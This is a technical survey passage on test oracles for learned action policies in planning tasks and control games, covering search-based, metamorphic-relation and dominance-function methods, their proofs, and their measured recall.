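In some tasks, the tester can confirm a bug without searching for a better run. Suppose the agent can always repair any harm an action does, and the tester generates test states by random walks from a state that the policy solves. From any test state, the agent could undo the walk and then follow the policy's original plan. Every test state is therefore solvable, and every failure is a bug. Steinmetz and colleagues call this the UndoQual oracle. The tester has to establish only once per task that actions are undoable, and can then immediately classify each failed run as a bug.

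Undoing an action does not have to restore the earlier state exactly. In the planning task VisitAll, a robot has to visit the required squares of a grid. No action makes a visited square unvisited, but the robot can step back to where it was, and having visited an extra square does no harm.

If every action has an exact inverse, the same idea gives a test for detours, called InvQuant. The tester compares the policy's cost from the test state s with the cost of returning to an earlier state s₀ and following the policy from there. In the parcel example, the second cost was the 3 for returning to B plus the 8 for delivering from B. In general, if a random walk of cost c leads from s₀ to s and the way back costs the same, s is a bug whenever V^π(s) − V^π(s₀) > c.

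### How much the searches found

Steinmetz and colleagues compared all of these oracles except enforced hill climbing and the full planners, using ASNet policies for ten kinds of planning task. They kept only the tasks that the policy solved from the initial state, because little can be learned from testing a hopeless policy. That left 24 of 30 tasks in Blocksworld and 24 of 60 in Transport, where trucks deliver packages, but only 6 of 51 in Matching Blocksworld, a variant with dead ends.

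For each task they spent up to five hours generating a pool of up to 200 test states. Each new state came from a random walk of at most five steps from a state already in the pool. The walks favoured actions after which the policy needed many steps to reach the goal, and a filter rejected states too similar to earlier ones. Each oracle then had ten hours for the whole pool.

For failed runs, recall here is the share of pool states the policy did not solve that an oracle flags as bugs under the goal objective. For successful runs, it is the share of solved pool states that an oracle flags as bugs under the cost objective.

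| Task | Unsolved states: UndoQual | Unsolved states: Lookahead | Solved states: InvQuant | Solved states: Lookahead | Solved states: Aras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 65.3% | 5.0% | 49.0% | 20.1% |
| Transport | 100% | 97.8% | 1.5% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Matching Blocksworld | not applicable | 0.5% | not applicable | 8.3% | 60.0% |

Every failure in Blocksworld and Transport was avoidable, so each unsolved state that Lookahead did not flag there was a missed bug. It missed about one in fifty in Transport, which suggests that changing one or two actions was nearly always enough for the policy to succeed. It missed about a third in Blocksworld and four fifths in VisitAll, where it flagged 19.8 per cent. In Matching Blocksworld, it flagged a very small share of unsolved states because hardly any of the failures were avoidable.

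The detour figures are harder to interpret. Computing optimal plans was infeasible on most of these tasks, so nobody knows how many of the unflagged states were also bugs. Aras found more than twice as many detours as Lookahead did in Gripper and Matching Blocksworld but fewer than half as many in Blocksworld, so neither oracle's figure is a good estimate of the total. The 60 per cent in Matching Blocksworld also comes from only six pools of about eight solved states each. InvQuant needs almost no computation but found few bugs anywhere, because going back and starting again is rarely the better option.

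These percentages don't measure how often the policies would fail in use, because the researchers biased the random walks towards states where the policies were more likely to do badly. When they switched off the preference for long policy runs, the share of avoidable failures in the Blocksworld pools fell from 64.4 to 8.5 per cent.

### What the search costs

Much of the computing time in these tests went into running the policies. An ASNet typically took at least 0.2 seconds to choose an action, and runs often had hundreds of steps, so a 300-step run took about a minute. In a state with ten applicable actions, looking two steps ahead produces about a hundred states from which to run the policy. At a minute each, that takes more than an hour and a half for one test state and about two weeks for a pool of 200. Looking three steps ahead would take about ten times as long. Eisenhut and colleagues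 saved time by stopping each alternative run once it could no longer be better than the original, but a failed run provides no such limit. Steinmetz and colleagues needed hours to obtain a meaningful result, which they considered acceptable for a policy that somebody has to certify.

In 2023, Eisenhut and colleagues compared a wider range of searches on most of the same policies, using new pools generated without the preference for long runs. Each search had up to 30 minutes per state and four hours per pool. The researchers counted solved and unsolved states together. In Transport, the combination of Aras and enforced hill climbing flagged 35.3 per cent of 2,797 states, A* 34.4 per cent, Lookahead 29.5 per cent and enforced hill climbing alone 17.4 per cent. A* can confirm fewer bugs than the combination because it returns nothing until it has a plan that it knows to be the cheapest, and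 it can run out of time first. Aras improves an existing plan and needs only to find one that is cheaper than the policy's.

This comparison favors slow oracles because it covers only the states that every oracle managed to process. Over the full four hours, speed made a visible difference. In Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport, at least one search-based oracle took over half an hour to catch up with an oracle that mainly compares states with one another, though it ended up finding clearly more bugs.

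The combination of Aras and enforced hill climbing has since served as a baseline for newer oracles. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, ran it on newer ASNet policies, with up to 100 test states and two hours per task. In Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and images on another planet, it confirmed 98.6 per cent of the policy's failures as avoidable. In Blocksworld it confirmed only 27.3 per cent. Every Blocksworld state is solvable, so all the failures there were avoidable and the search missed nearly three quarters of them. A tester could have confirmed them all with the argument about undoing actions.

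In Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and can block their own way, the search confirmed none of 2,569 failures as avoidable. When Sievers and colleagues added comparisons with other states and other policies, the combined oracle showed that at least 9.6 per cent of these failures were avoidable. A tester using only the search might have wrongly concluded that the policy had been given impossible situations.

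The contrast between Rovers and Floortile also makes it risky to rank policies by their number of confirmed bugs. A search confirms most failures where plans are easy to find but can miss all of them where plans are hard to find, so a policy that fails mainly in difficult states can appear to have fewer bugs than one that makes as many avoidable mistakes in easy states.

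## Comparing a state with an easier one

When plans are hard to find, the tester can sometimes use the policy's own successes instead of a search. Suppose the policy gets through heavy traffic in the Highway game without crashing. The tester then removes one of the cars ahead, keeps everything else the same, including the random seed, and runs the policy again. If the policy crashes this time, the crash was avoidable, because the driving that worked in heavy traffic would also have worked with one car fewer.

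Enişer and colleagues proposed this test as a metamorphic relation between the outcomes of two whole runs. A policy that succeeds from one state should also succeed from an easier one. Success from the easier state and failure from the harder one is not evidence of a bug, since even a perfect driver may get through light traffic and crash in heavy traffic. The two cases are easy to confuse, and a sentence in the introduction to Enişer's thesis reverses them, although his formal definition is correct.

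### What "easier" means

Eniser and colleagues say that a state t relaxes a state s if t is at least as easy as s in the following sense. For every policy πₛ, there is a policy πₜ that succeeds from t on every random seed for which πₛ succeeds from s. The two policies may differ. In the highway example, πₜ can make the same driving decisions as πₛ and ignore the gap where the missing car would have been.

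The definition fixes πₜ before the seed, and the proof depends on this order. Suppose the best policy fails from s in 10 per cent of runs, while from t a policy has to guess the result of a coin toss, so every policy fails half the time. If πₜ could depend on the seed, t would still count as easier than s, because for each seed some guess is right.

The oracle rests on two claims, both for a state t that relaxes s. If the tested policy π fails more often from t than from s, then t is a bug. If π succeeds from s with some seed but fails from t with the same seed, then the failed run is a seed-bug, meaning that another policy would have survived it under the same random events. The proof of the claim about bugs is a chain of three comparisons:

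P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

P(π, s) is the probability that π fails from s, and P*(s) is the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s. The tester has observed that P(π, t) > P(π, s), and P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) because no policy can do better than the best. To show that P*(s) ≥ P*(t), take a policy that achieves P*(s). By the definition of an easier state, some policy succeeds from t with every seed for which this one succeeds from s, so it fails from t at most as often as the first policy fails from s. Together, these inequalities give P(π, t) > P*(t), which is the definition of a bug.

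The policy π succeeds from s with the given seed, so by definition some policy succeeds from t with that seed. Since π fails from t with that seed, the claim about seed-bugs follows.

If the policy crashes in 20 per cent of runs in heavy traffic and in 35 per cent with one car fewer, then 20 per cent is an achievable bound, as discussed earlier, for the lighter traffic. Some policy crashes there at most that often, so the tested one is at least 15 percentage points worse than the best. Steinmetz and colleagues showed that a good achievable bound for one of two states would confirm, on its own, anything that comparing them confirms. The relaxation provides that bound, and the tester only has to run the policy from s, not solve t.

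Under this definition, when nothing in the task is random, a state t relaxes s whenever t is solvable or s is not. Any two solvable states therefore relax each other, however little they have in common. A tester cannot check the definition directly, because that would mean finding out whether t is solvable, which is the original question. The tester needs some other reason to believe that t is easier, such as the removal of an obstacle.

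Eniser and colleagues suggest several changes that should make a state easier. A tester can give the agent more fuel, postpone a deadline or widen the time window in which an action is possible. They expect that a program could change resources and deadlines in any task that has them. Eisenhut and colleagues later derived relations between states and easier ones from the formal description of a planning task.

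### Rules about actions

Older metamorphic tests of driving networks, such as the one about slowing down in rain, compare actions instead of outcomes. The tester alters a camera image, for example by adding rain, and checks how the network's steering angle or speed changes. A tester who makes the state easier by removing a car, and then compares outcomes, does not need to know how the correct action changes.

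Gross and colleagues give a similar rule for their spaceship. If the tester doubles the gravity, the policy should use more thrust. But a policy might let the ship fall for longer and then brake hard. It would then use less thrust at some heights than under normal gravity, but could still land safely. Another policy might use more thrust throughout, as the rule requires, and still crash. In both cases the rule gives the wrong verdict if the tester only wants to know whether a crash was avoidable.

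Relations between states and actions can also serve the weaker purpose of expressing knowledge about a task, without assuming that any particular action the agent chose was correct. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses them this way. Rules about behaviour can also catch faults that leave the outcome unchanged. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) reports such faults in robots, and checking the final state missed most of them. Comparing outcomes in two states cannot catch a car that swerves wildly but never hits anything, unless the tester counts swerving as a failure.

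### Three ways to use the relation

Eniser and colleagues built the relation into a testing tool called π-fuzz. It generates a pool of test states and then makes easier or harder versions of each one. They wrote these changes by hand for three games:

| Game | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | remove a random car ahead | add a car at a safe distance |
| LunarLander | lower the ground | raise the ground |
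| BipedalWalker | make the terrain smoother | make the terrain rougher |

BipedalWalker is a standard game in which a two-legged robot must cross uneven ground without falling. Each action sets the force at four joints. The terrain and the initial forces in the joints are random, but once the robot starts, the same actions always have the same effect.

The basic seed-bug oracle starts from a failed run. It makes a harder version of the test state, runs the policy from there with the same seed, and repeats this up to 500 times. If the policy succeeds even once, the original failure was avoidable, because the test state is easier than one the policy handled.

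The bug oracle compares failure rates instead of single runs. It runs the policy 50 times from the test state and 50 times from each harder version, and flags the test state as soon as a harder version has a lower failure rate. If none does, the oracle stops after 500 versions, having run the policy 25,050 times for a single test state.

The extended seed-bug oracle handles test states from which the policy succeeds. A successful run cannot be a seed-bug, but the policy may still fail from an easier version of the state. The oracle makes 500 easier versions and reports every one from which the policy fails with the same seed, so its alarms are about these new states, not the original one in the pool.

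All three oracles confirm a bug only when the policy fails in one state and succeeds in a harder one. This is most likely when the two states are almost equally difficult. A policy that crashes in light traffic is unlikely to do better with ten more cars, and one that copes with heavy traffic will probably cope with an empty road too. π-fuzz therefore only compares states that differ by a single change.

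This need for small changes makes it hard to reuse existing relaxations from planning research. Researchers developed most of them to estimate the distance to the goal quickly, which requires drastically simplifying the whole task. A policy trained on the original task may not behave sensibly in the simplified one, and if it does, it will rarely fail there after succeeding in the original task.

### Generating the test states

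The pool starts with one random initial state. π-fuzz proposes each new state by taking a random walk from an existing pool state 80 per cent of the time and from a fresh initial state otherwise. The walks last up to 3 steps in Highway, where random driving soon leads to a crash, and up to 25 steps in the other two games. The tool treats each state as a list of numbers and adds the new one to the pool only if its Euclidean distance from every state already there is large enough.

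In a fifth of the walks, π-fuzz samples actions from the policy network's probabilities, because purely random actions can leave the agent in hopeless situations. This made a large difference in LunarLander, where the basic oracle found 59.1 seed-bugs on average when some walks used the policy and 22.5 when none did. It made little difference in Highway and BipedalWalker.

Without the distance requirement, the oracle found 336.2 seed-bugs in LunarLander instead of 59.1, though these states were more alike. According to Enişer, adding one sufficiently different state took between 73 and 120 seconds on average, while adding a state without the requirement took less than a hundredth of a second. The basic oracle took 0.4 seconds to judge a state in Highway and 6.1 seconds in BipedalWalker. Most of the computing time in these experiments therefore went into finding varied states rather than judging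 them.

### Results in the three games

Eniser and colleagues ran every experiment eight times, with a limit of 24 hours each. Highway was the only game small enough for exact oracles to check the results. The exact oracle for seed-bugs tried every possible continuation of a failed run under its seed. The exact oracle for bugs compared the policy's failure probability with the lowest achievable one.

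Enişer's thesis repeats the experiments, estimating each failure rate from 30 runs instead of 50. The table shows average counts for the pool states in Highway.

| Highway | Eniser and colleagues | Enişer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-bugs in the pool, by the exact oracle | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Seed-bugs flagged by the basic oracle | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| Seed-bugs flagged by the rule "don't change the action" | 40.3 | 38.5 |
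| Bugs in the pool, by the exact oracle | 588.7 | 650.1 |
| Bugs flagged by the bug oracle | 553.2 | 631.6 |

In the first set of experiments, the basic oracle found about 89 per cent of all the seed-bugs in the pool, missing fewer than nine per pool. This is a strong result for a method that never searches for a better drive, but the game was small and the policy drove fairly well.

There were about seven times as many bugs as seed-bugs because π-fuzz tries only one seed per pool state when it looks for seed-bugs. The policy survives most of those runs, and a successful run cannot be a seed-bug. With other seeds, the policy crashes from many of the same states more often than it should. More than half of the roughly one thousand states in the pool were bugs, even though Eniser and colleagues describe the policy as well trained.

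The rule "don't change the action" stands in for older tests based on rules about actions. It flags a test state if the policy succeeds from a harder version of that state after choosing a different first action. The idea is that whatever worked in the harder state would also have worked in the easier one. The rule compares only first actions, so it misses failures in which the policy starts the same way in both states and goes wrong later. It can also raise false alarms, because it does not check whether the policy fails from the test state, and a different first action may work just as well. Eniser and colleagues counted only its correct alarms. Even with this advantage, it found only about half of the seed-bugs in Highway and did far worse than the basic oracle in the other two games.

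LunarLander was too large for an exact oracle. Enişer instead searched all possible continuations, with a limit of 15 minutes per state, and found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable. The true share may be higher, because the search could prove a crash unavoidable only if it finished in time.

Eniser and colleagues also tested whether the seed-bugs in LunarLander were real bugs or just bad luck with one seed. For each one, they estimated the policy's failure rate from 50 runs in the easier state, where it had failed, and 50 in the harder state, where it had succeeded. In 98 per cent of cases the policy failed more often in the easier state, which makes that state a bug if it really is easier than the other.

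In BipedalWalker, the basic oracle found 13.3 seed-bugs on average. Since the robot's actions have no random effects, every seed-bug there is also a bug, again provided smoother terrain is easier. No search or exact oracle checked these results.

The extended oracle found by far the most seed-bugs in Enişer's experiments, about 16,000 in Highway and 17,000 in LunarLander. These counts overstate the number of separate mistakes, because the oracle makes up to 500 variants of the same state and a single weakness of the policy can show up in hundreds of them. The tool also edits the state directly, so some variants may be states that no real run would reach. The definition of a bug does not require a state to be reachable, but a developer deciding what to fix would care whether it is.

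### Fifty runs and five hundred comparisons

The proof for bugs uses exact failure probabilities, but the bug oracle uses estimates. It runs up to 500 comparisons for each test state and raises an alarm if even one of them indicates a bug, so random errors in the estimates have many opportunities to cause a false alarm.

A calculation that is not in either publication shows how serious this could be. Suppose the policy fails in 10 per cent of runs from every state and no policy can do better, so there are no bugs to find. The probability that all 50 runs from a given state succeed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. With 500 comparison states, the probability that this happens in at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent.

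The oracle raises an alarm if any comparison state has fewer failures than the test state, even if that comparison state has some failures too. The test state will typically have about five failures in 50 runs, and each comparison state has a 43 per cent chance of having four or fewer. The probability of an alarm is about 99 per cent, averaged over every possible number of failures in the test state. The oracle would wrongly report nearly every state as a bug.

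The supposedly harder states in this example are no harder for the policy, which is unfavourable to the oracle. If they are harder, false alarms become less likely, though more slowly than one might expect. Suppose the test state has five failures in 50 runs and the policy's true failure rate in every comparison state is 20 per cent. Each comparison state has a 1.8 per cent chance of four or fewer failures, so with 500 of them an alarm is still almost certain. At a true rate of 30 per cent, the chance of an alarm falls to about 8 per cent.

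These figures assume that all runs are independent. Using the same 50 seeds in every state could reduce the noise, because the policy would tend to fail in the same runs when random events affect both states in the same way. Neither Eniser and colleagues nor Enişer says whether the bug oracle does this or describes a correction for the number of comparisons. Enişer leaves confidence bounds on the failure rates to future work.

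He does share seeds in another of the thesis's examples, which states the LunarLander relation in a specification language called Nomos. The test draws ten seeds, runs the policy with each seed from both the original state and the state with lower ground, and requires at least as many successes with the lower ground. Sharing seeds makes the comparison fairer, but seven successes with the lower ground against eight from the original state still counts as a violation, and ten runs from each state are too few to show that the difference is real.

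The Highway results suggest that noise did much less damage there than in the calculation. An oracle that raised alarms at random would have flagged nearly the whole pool, whereas this one flagged fewer states than the exact oracle. A likely reason is that noise matters only at intermediate failure rates, since no comparison state can have fewer failures than a state from which the policy never fails, and a crash that is certain from a state is also certain in every harder version.

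Still, the totals do not prove that all 553.2 alarms were correct, since 530 real bugs and 23 false alarms would give almost the same total. Eniser and colleagues infer from the proof that everything the bug oracle flags is also a bug according to the exact oracle. That inference is valid for exact probabilities but not for estimates from 50 runs.

The 98 per cent figure for LunarLander is more reliable. In that check, the basic oracle selected the harder state before anyone estimated the failure rates, so there was only one comparison per seed-bug. If the two true rates were equal, the easier state would have the higher estimate at most half the time, so chance alone cannot plausibly explain 98 per cent.

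This also suggests a simple remedy for the bug oracle. The tester can use the 500 comparisons to find a promising pair of states, then run the policy from both again with new seeds and judge the pair by the new runs alone. The new runs give an unbiased comparison because they were not used to choose the pair. If the tester repeats this for a thousand pool states, some false alarms will remain, but the tester can keep them rare by doing enough new runs.

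The basic oracle avoids these problems because it compares two individual runs, each of which either fails or does not. If the relation is valid, running the oracle 500 times cannot produce a false alarm.

### Failures that the comparison misses

A policy that fails from both states triggers no alarm, even if both failures were avoidable. For example, a lunar lander that never fires its engines crashes from every height. The oracle has no success in a harder state to compare these crashes with, so it reports no fault, just as it would for a perfect policy.

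The number of alarms can therefore rise as a policy improves. Suppose that further training teaches the policy to handle some dense traffic but not similar, lighter traffic. Its failures in the lighter traffic were already avoidable, but the oracle can confirm this only once the policy succeeds in the denser traffic. Comparing two policies by number of alarms can thus make the better one look worse.

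The high recall in Highway depends on the policy for the same reason. This policy usually reaches the end of the road, so most of its avoidable failures have a successful run nearby. A weaker policy would have fewer such runs, and recall could be much lower on the same road.

The choice of changes also limits which mistakes the oracle can find. In Highway, π-fuzz makes a state harder only by adding a car. Suppose the policy crashes because it misjudges its own speed. It might have succeeded easily in the same traffic at a lower speed, but the tester may never see it succeed in denser traffic, which is what would expose the mistake. More kinds of changes could expose more mistakes, but someone has to show that each kind makes the task easier or harder.

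### Whether the easier state is really easier

Removing a car is the most convincing of the three ways to make a state easier. The other drivers in Highway keep their speed and never change lanes, so none of them reacts to the missing car. The policy can drive as before, with one fewer car to avoid.

Two details of the simulator could still invalidate the argument. First, cars enter the road at random, and if they can enter wherever there is a gap, removing a car makes room for a new one. Second, if the simulator makes a separate random draw for each car to decide whether it leaves the road, removing a car changes which draw goes to which car, and the same seed no longer produces the same traffic.

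The tester can try to settle both doubts about a particular seed-bug by taking the actions from the successful run on the harder state and replaying them from the easier state with the same seed. If the car gets through, the failure was avoidable, whether or not the general relation holds. If it crashes, the alarm remains unconfirmed.

When drivers react to one another, removing a car can make the task harder. Suppose a van on a side road is waiting for an approaching car to pass before pulling out. If the tester removes that car, the van may pull out directly in front of the tested policy's car. The policy may then have no way to avoid a crash, even though it succeeded in the denser traffic. This limits the method in realistic driving simulators, where other drivers usually react.

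Lower ground in LunarLander gives the craft more time to brake, but it does not clearly meet the definition. Enişer argues that the decisions that avoid a crash in the harder state also avoid one in the easier state. Copying those decisions would bring the craft to the height of the original ground, and it would still have to descend from there. A craft that arrives there slowly and upright can very probably land. But the engines' force is random, and the definition requires success with every seed that worked on the higher ground.

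To confirm a bug, the tester only needs the best achievable failure rate to be no higher when the ground is lower, which is plausible if the craft has fuel to spare. But the spaceship in Gross and colleagues' task can run out of fuel. If it had just enough to land on the original ground, a longer descent could make a crash unavoidable, so lowering the ground would not be a valid relaxation in that task.

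Smoother terrain in BipedalWalker is the hardest case to justify. Applying the same joint forces generally won't work, because changing the bumps changes when the feet touch the ground. The definition allows a different way of walking, which may well succeed. But π-fuzz takes random walks of up to 25 steps before the test begins, so the robot may already be leaning forward with one foot about to land on a bump. If that bump is flattened, the foot could land too late to stop the robot from falling. Smoother terrain is easier on average, but the proof requires it to be easier from the particular state in the test.

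Adding an impossible obstacle to the harder state cannot cause a false alarm from the basic oracle. If no policy can survive in that state, the tested policy fails there too, and the oracle only wastes one of its 500 attempts. A false alarm arises only when the supposedly easier state is not easier. Enişer mentions among the threats to validity that adding an obstacle could make a crash unavoidable, and π-fuzz therefore adds cars only at a safe distance, but the basic oracle does not need this precaution to avoid false alarms.

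Software testers face the same uncertainty about ordinary programs. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, illustrate this by testing a small calculator on 100 random pairs of digits. One of their relations requires the output to increase when the tester multiplies both inputs by the same number greater than one. The calculator added correctly, but this relation failed in 1 per cent of the addition tests because it is wrong when both inputs are 0.

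Duque-Torres and colleagues record which inputs violate a relation and use a program to look for patterns among them. If a relation fails on every input, they assume that it does not apply to the function. This is reasonable for a calculator, but it would also hide the fault in a program that is always wrong. A tester of walking robots could similarly record where the robot's feet were when each alarm occurred. If most alarms came from states with a foot on or just above a bump, the tester would have reason to doubt the relation before concluding that the policy was at fault.

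## Computing automatically which states are easier

The relations in the three games depended on someone's argument that removing a car, lowering the ground or smoothing the terrain makes a state easier. A classical planning task comes with a complete formal description of its variables, actions and goal, from which a program can work out which states are easier. Eisenhut and colleagues built their test oracles on such a program. It also calculates how much the plan costs of two states can differ, so the tester can learn something even from comparing the test state with a slightly easier one.

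### Simulation relations

Robin Milner introduced simulation relations in 1971 to check whether one system can reproduce everything another does. A state t simulates a state s if every action that leads from s to a state s′ also leads from t to a state t′ that simulates s′. In planning, t must also satisfy the goal whenever s does. Every plan that works from s then also works from t. For example, a truck with more fuel can make every trip that the same truck could make with less.

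This definition is too strict for many useful comparisons. Suppose a truck has to take a parcel from A to B. The task is easier if the parcel is already on the truck, but that state does not simulate the one in which the parcel is on the ground at A, because the truck cannot load a parcel that is already on board. Torralba and Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulation-Based Admissible Dominance Pruning*, use a looser condition. The agent in t may respond to an action in s with a different action that costs no more, or with no action at all. This still guarantees that the best plan from t costs no more than the best plan from s. Earlier methods of this sort recognised only simple cases, such as having more of some resource.

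Even the looser condition fails for two states that differ only in where the truck is. A truck at A can load a parcel there immediately, while a truck at B has to drive first, and the reverse holds for a parcel at B. Neither state is always at least as good as the other, but they are never more than one drive apart.

Torralba (2017), in *From Qualitative to Quantitative Dominance Pruning for Optimal Planning*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a number. A dominance function D assigns a value to each ordered pair of states such that, whenever s is solvable,

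D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t)

where h* is the cost of the best plan. The value is a guarantee about t:

| D(s, t) | The best plan from t |
|---|---|
| 3 | costs at least 3 less than the best plan from s |
| 0 | costs no more than the best plan from s |
| −2 | costs at most 2 more than the best plan from s |
| −∞ | could cost any amount, or might not exist |

D(s, t) and D(t, s) are separate values, and both can be negative. For example, if a drive costs 1, both are −1 for two states that differ only in the truck's position. A finite D(s, t) guarantees that t is solvable if s is.

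### Adding up the factors

A program could compute a simulation by comparing all pairs of states in the task, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. *What Makes You Special?* (Tollund, Larsen and Torralba, 2025) explains that planners avoid this by working on factors instead. A factor covers only one variable or a small group of them, so it has few states. In the parcel task, one factor holds the truck's two positions and another holds the parcel's three (at A, on the truck, at B).

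Torralba's method starts with values that may be too high and lowers them until they are safe. For each pair of states in a factor, it takes each action available in the first state and finds the best response from the second. It then adds up the difference in action costs, the current value for the resulting pair of states, and any advantage or harm the response causes in the other factors. If the total for any action is below the pair's current value, the method lowers the value to that total. It repeats this until no value changes.

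Suppose every action has a cost of 1. The goal does not mention the truck's position, so the value for moving the truck from A to B starts at 0. The program then checks the action of loading a parcel at A. From B, the best response is to drive to A and load there, which takes one more action, so the value drops to −1. The extra drive has no side effects, because driving changes only the truck's position. In the parcel's factor, being on the truck is worth 1 more than being at A, because the parcel has already been loaded. Being at B is worth another 1, because it has also been unloaded.

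To compare two complete states, the program adds the values from all the factors. For example, a task might have two parcels to deliver to B. In state s, the truck and both parcels are at A. In state t, the truck is at B, the first parcel has arrived and the second is still at A. The truck contributes −1, the first parcel 2 and the second 0, so D(s, t) = 1. The true difference is also 1, since the best plan takes five actions from s (two loads, a drive and two unloads) and four from t.

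However, the sum is often too low. Without the second parcel, D(s, t) is still 1, but the best plan takes three actions from s and none from t, where the goal is already met. The truck's −1 allows for an unnecessary trip back to A. Torralba proves that the sum is never too high, so the approximation can make an oracle miss bugs but cannot cause a false alarm.

The program computes the factor values once per task and afterwards only looks them up and adds them. In Torralba's experiments, this preparation took less than 30 seconds in most kinds of task, though it ran out of time in a few. Larger factors capture more of the interaction between variables, but Eisenhut and colleagues limit each factor to 10,000 transitions because larger ones slowed the computation and barely improved the values.

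### The test for a bug

Let V^π(s) be the cost of the policy's run from s. If the policy reaches the goal from s and D(s, t) is finite, then Eisenhut and colleagues report t as a bug whenever

V^π(s) − V^π(t) < D(s, t)

This test follows from a short chain of inequalities:

h*(t) ≤ h*(s) − D(s, t) ≤ V^π(s) − D(s, t)

The first step rearranges the definition of D, and the second holds because the policy's plan from s cannot cost less than the best plan from s. Some plan from t therefore costs no more than the right-hand side, so if the policy's plan from t costs more, a better plan exists.

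Suppose the policy reaches the goal at a cost of 10 from s and 13 from t, and D(s, t) = −2, which means t may be up to 2 harder than s. The difference in the policy's costs, 10 − 13 = −3, is less than −2, so t is a bug, and some plan from t costs at most 12. If the policy's cost from t were 12, the extra difficulty could account for the whole increase, and the test would give no verdict.

Now suppose the policy's cost is 10 from both states and D(s, t) = 3. Because t is at least 3 easier than s, there must be a plan from t with cost 7 or less. The test confirms the bug because the difference between the policy's two costs, 0, is less than 3. A tester who knew only from a hand-made relation that t is no harder than s would miss this bug, since the policy does equally well from both states. Such a relation corresponds to a dominance function whose only values are 0 and −∞.

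If the policy fails from t, its cost there is infinite, so any finite value of D(s, t) confirms the bug. Even a value of −100 proves that t is solvable, so the failure was avoidable. A very rough dominance function can therefore separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones, whereas finding small detours requires accurate values.

The test proves that a better plan exists but does not produce one. After a successful search, the tester can replay the plan to check that it reaches the goal. With this test, the tester has to trust the program that computed D, and a bug in that program could cause false alarms that the tester couldn't catch by replaying a plan.

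### Changing one variable

Eisenhut and colleagues use the test in two kinds of oracle. The state-morphing oracle is the more similar of the two to π-fuzz. It takes a test state t and lists the states that differ from t in exactly one variable. It discards each state s for which D(s, t) is −∞, picks up to ten of the rest at random, and runs the policy from each in turn, stopping if a run shows that t is a bug.

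The oracle changes only one variable because each further change adds another chance that one of the factors contributes −∞ to the sum D, which would make the whole sum −∞. The inequality holds even if the agent could not reach the changed state from the task's initial state.

The oracle can also stop many runs early, because a run from s is useful only while its cost stays below the limit V^π(t) + D(s, t). For example, if the cost from t is 13 and D(s, t) = −2, the oracle can stop the run from s once its cost reaches 11. If the limit is zero or negative, the oracle doesn't start the run. As with Lookahead, there is no limit when the policy has failed from t.

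Even with these savings, the method may need ten extra policy runs for one test state, which takes a long time with slow networks such as ASNets.

### Keeping a bound for every state

The bound-maintenance oracle reuses earlier runs. For every state s it has seen, it stores an achievable bound u(s), which starts as the policy's own cost, or infinity if the policy failed. The oracle compares each new test state t with the stored states and lowers u(t) to u(s) − D(s, t) whenever that value is smaller. In the first example, the bound for t drops from 13 to 12, which is less than the policy's cost, so t is a bug.

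The oracle compares each pair of states in both directions, so testing a new state can also lead it to flag an old one. If t was tested first and not flagged, the oracle can still flag it later, when the policy solves s for 10. Neither comparison requires running the policy again.

A run also gives bounds for all the states along it, because the policy's cost from an intermediate state is the cost of the rest of the run. The oracle compares these states too, working backwards from the end of the run. Suppose a run starts in state q and reaches t after actions costing 4. The policy's cost from q is 4 + 13 = 17. When the bound for t drops to 12, the bound for q drops to 16, so q is also a bug. The oracle records which state followed which in all its runs, so it can pass an improvement back to every earlier state on record.

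This also works for failed runs. If one contains a state t comparable to a state the policy has solved, then t and every earlier state on that run are bugs. To avoid reporting one mistake many times, Eisenhut and colleagues count only the test states in their results.

### Adding search

When all bounds come from the policy's own runs, the oracle, like π-fuzz, cannot detect a policy that fails everywhere. A plan from any other source removes this limitation. Eisenhut and colleagues therefore added search in two ways.

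One is a short greedy search from the test state, which always continues from the state that appears closest to the goal and stops after 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. The search can be useful even if it doesn't reach the goal. If it reaches a state x at a cost of 3, and comparing x with a stored state gives a bound of 6, then the test state has a bound of 9. Searching beyond 1,000 steps usually took more time than the extra information justified.

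The other is to call a separate search tool when the comparisons have not confirmed a bug. Eisenhut and colleagues used Aras together with enforced hill climbing. If the tool finds a better bound, the oracle stores it and passes it to comparable states and to earlier states on the same runs. One plan found by a slow search can then confirm several bugs, including some in states the tool never examined.

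### Results in nine domains

Eisenhut and colleagues tested these oracles in the same 2023 experiments as the search-based ones, on nine domains (kinds of planning task). The four-hour limit per task included the time to compute the dominance function. The figures again cover only the joint pool, which is the set of states that every oracle in the comparison had processed.

Recall here is the share of all states in the joint pool, solved and unsolved, that an oracle flags as bugs under the cost objective. "Combined" means stored bounds with a 100-step search, followed by Aras or hill climbing. The Lookahead oracle tries up to two actions and then returns control to the policy.

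| Domain | States in joint pool | State-morphing | Bounds without search | Aras and hill climbing | Lookahead | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 740 | 42.7% | 52.7% | 54.5% | 48.9% | 58.1% |
| Transport | 2,797 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.5% | 35.4% |
| Gripper | 1,966 | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.1% | 45.6% | 84.1% |
| Storage | 1,170 | 10.8% | 3.8% | 32.6% | 28.9% | 32.6% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 696 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 5.6% | 9.6% |
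| Blocksworld | 481 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 34.7% |

Comparing states works well in Satellite, where spacecraft point instruments at targets and take images. Stored bounds alone flagged nearly as many states there as Aras and hill climbing did. Combining the bounds with search flagged about 27 more of the 740 states than search alone, so the two methods found partly different bugs.

The comparisons are much more useful in some domains than in others. Eisenhut and colleagues describe stored bounds without search as already very effective, which fits Satellite and Transport but not Storage or the two Blocksworld domains. In Storage, state-morphing found nearly three times as many bugs as the stored bounds did, probably because it creates states comparable with the test state, while the bounds oracle relies on some earlier run having passed through one.

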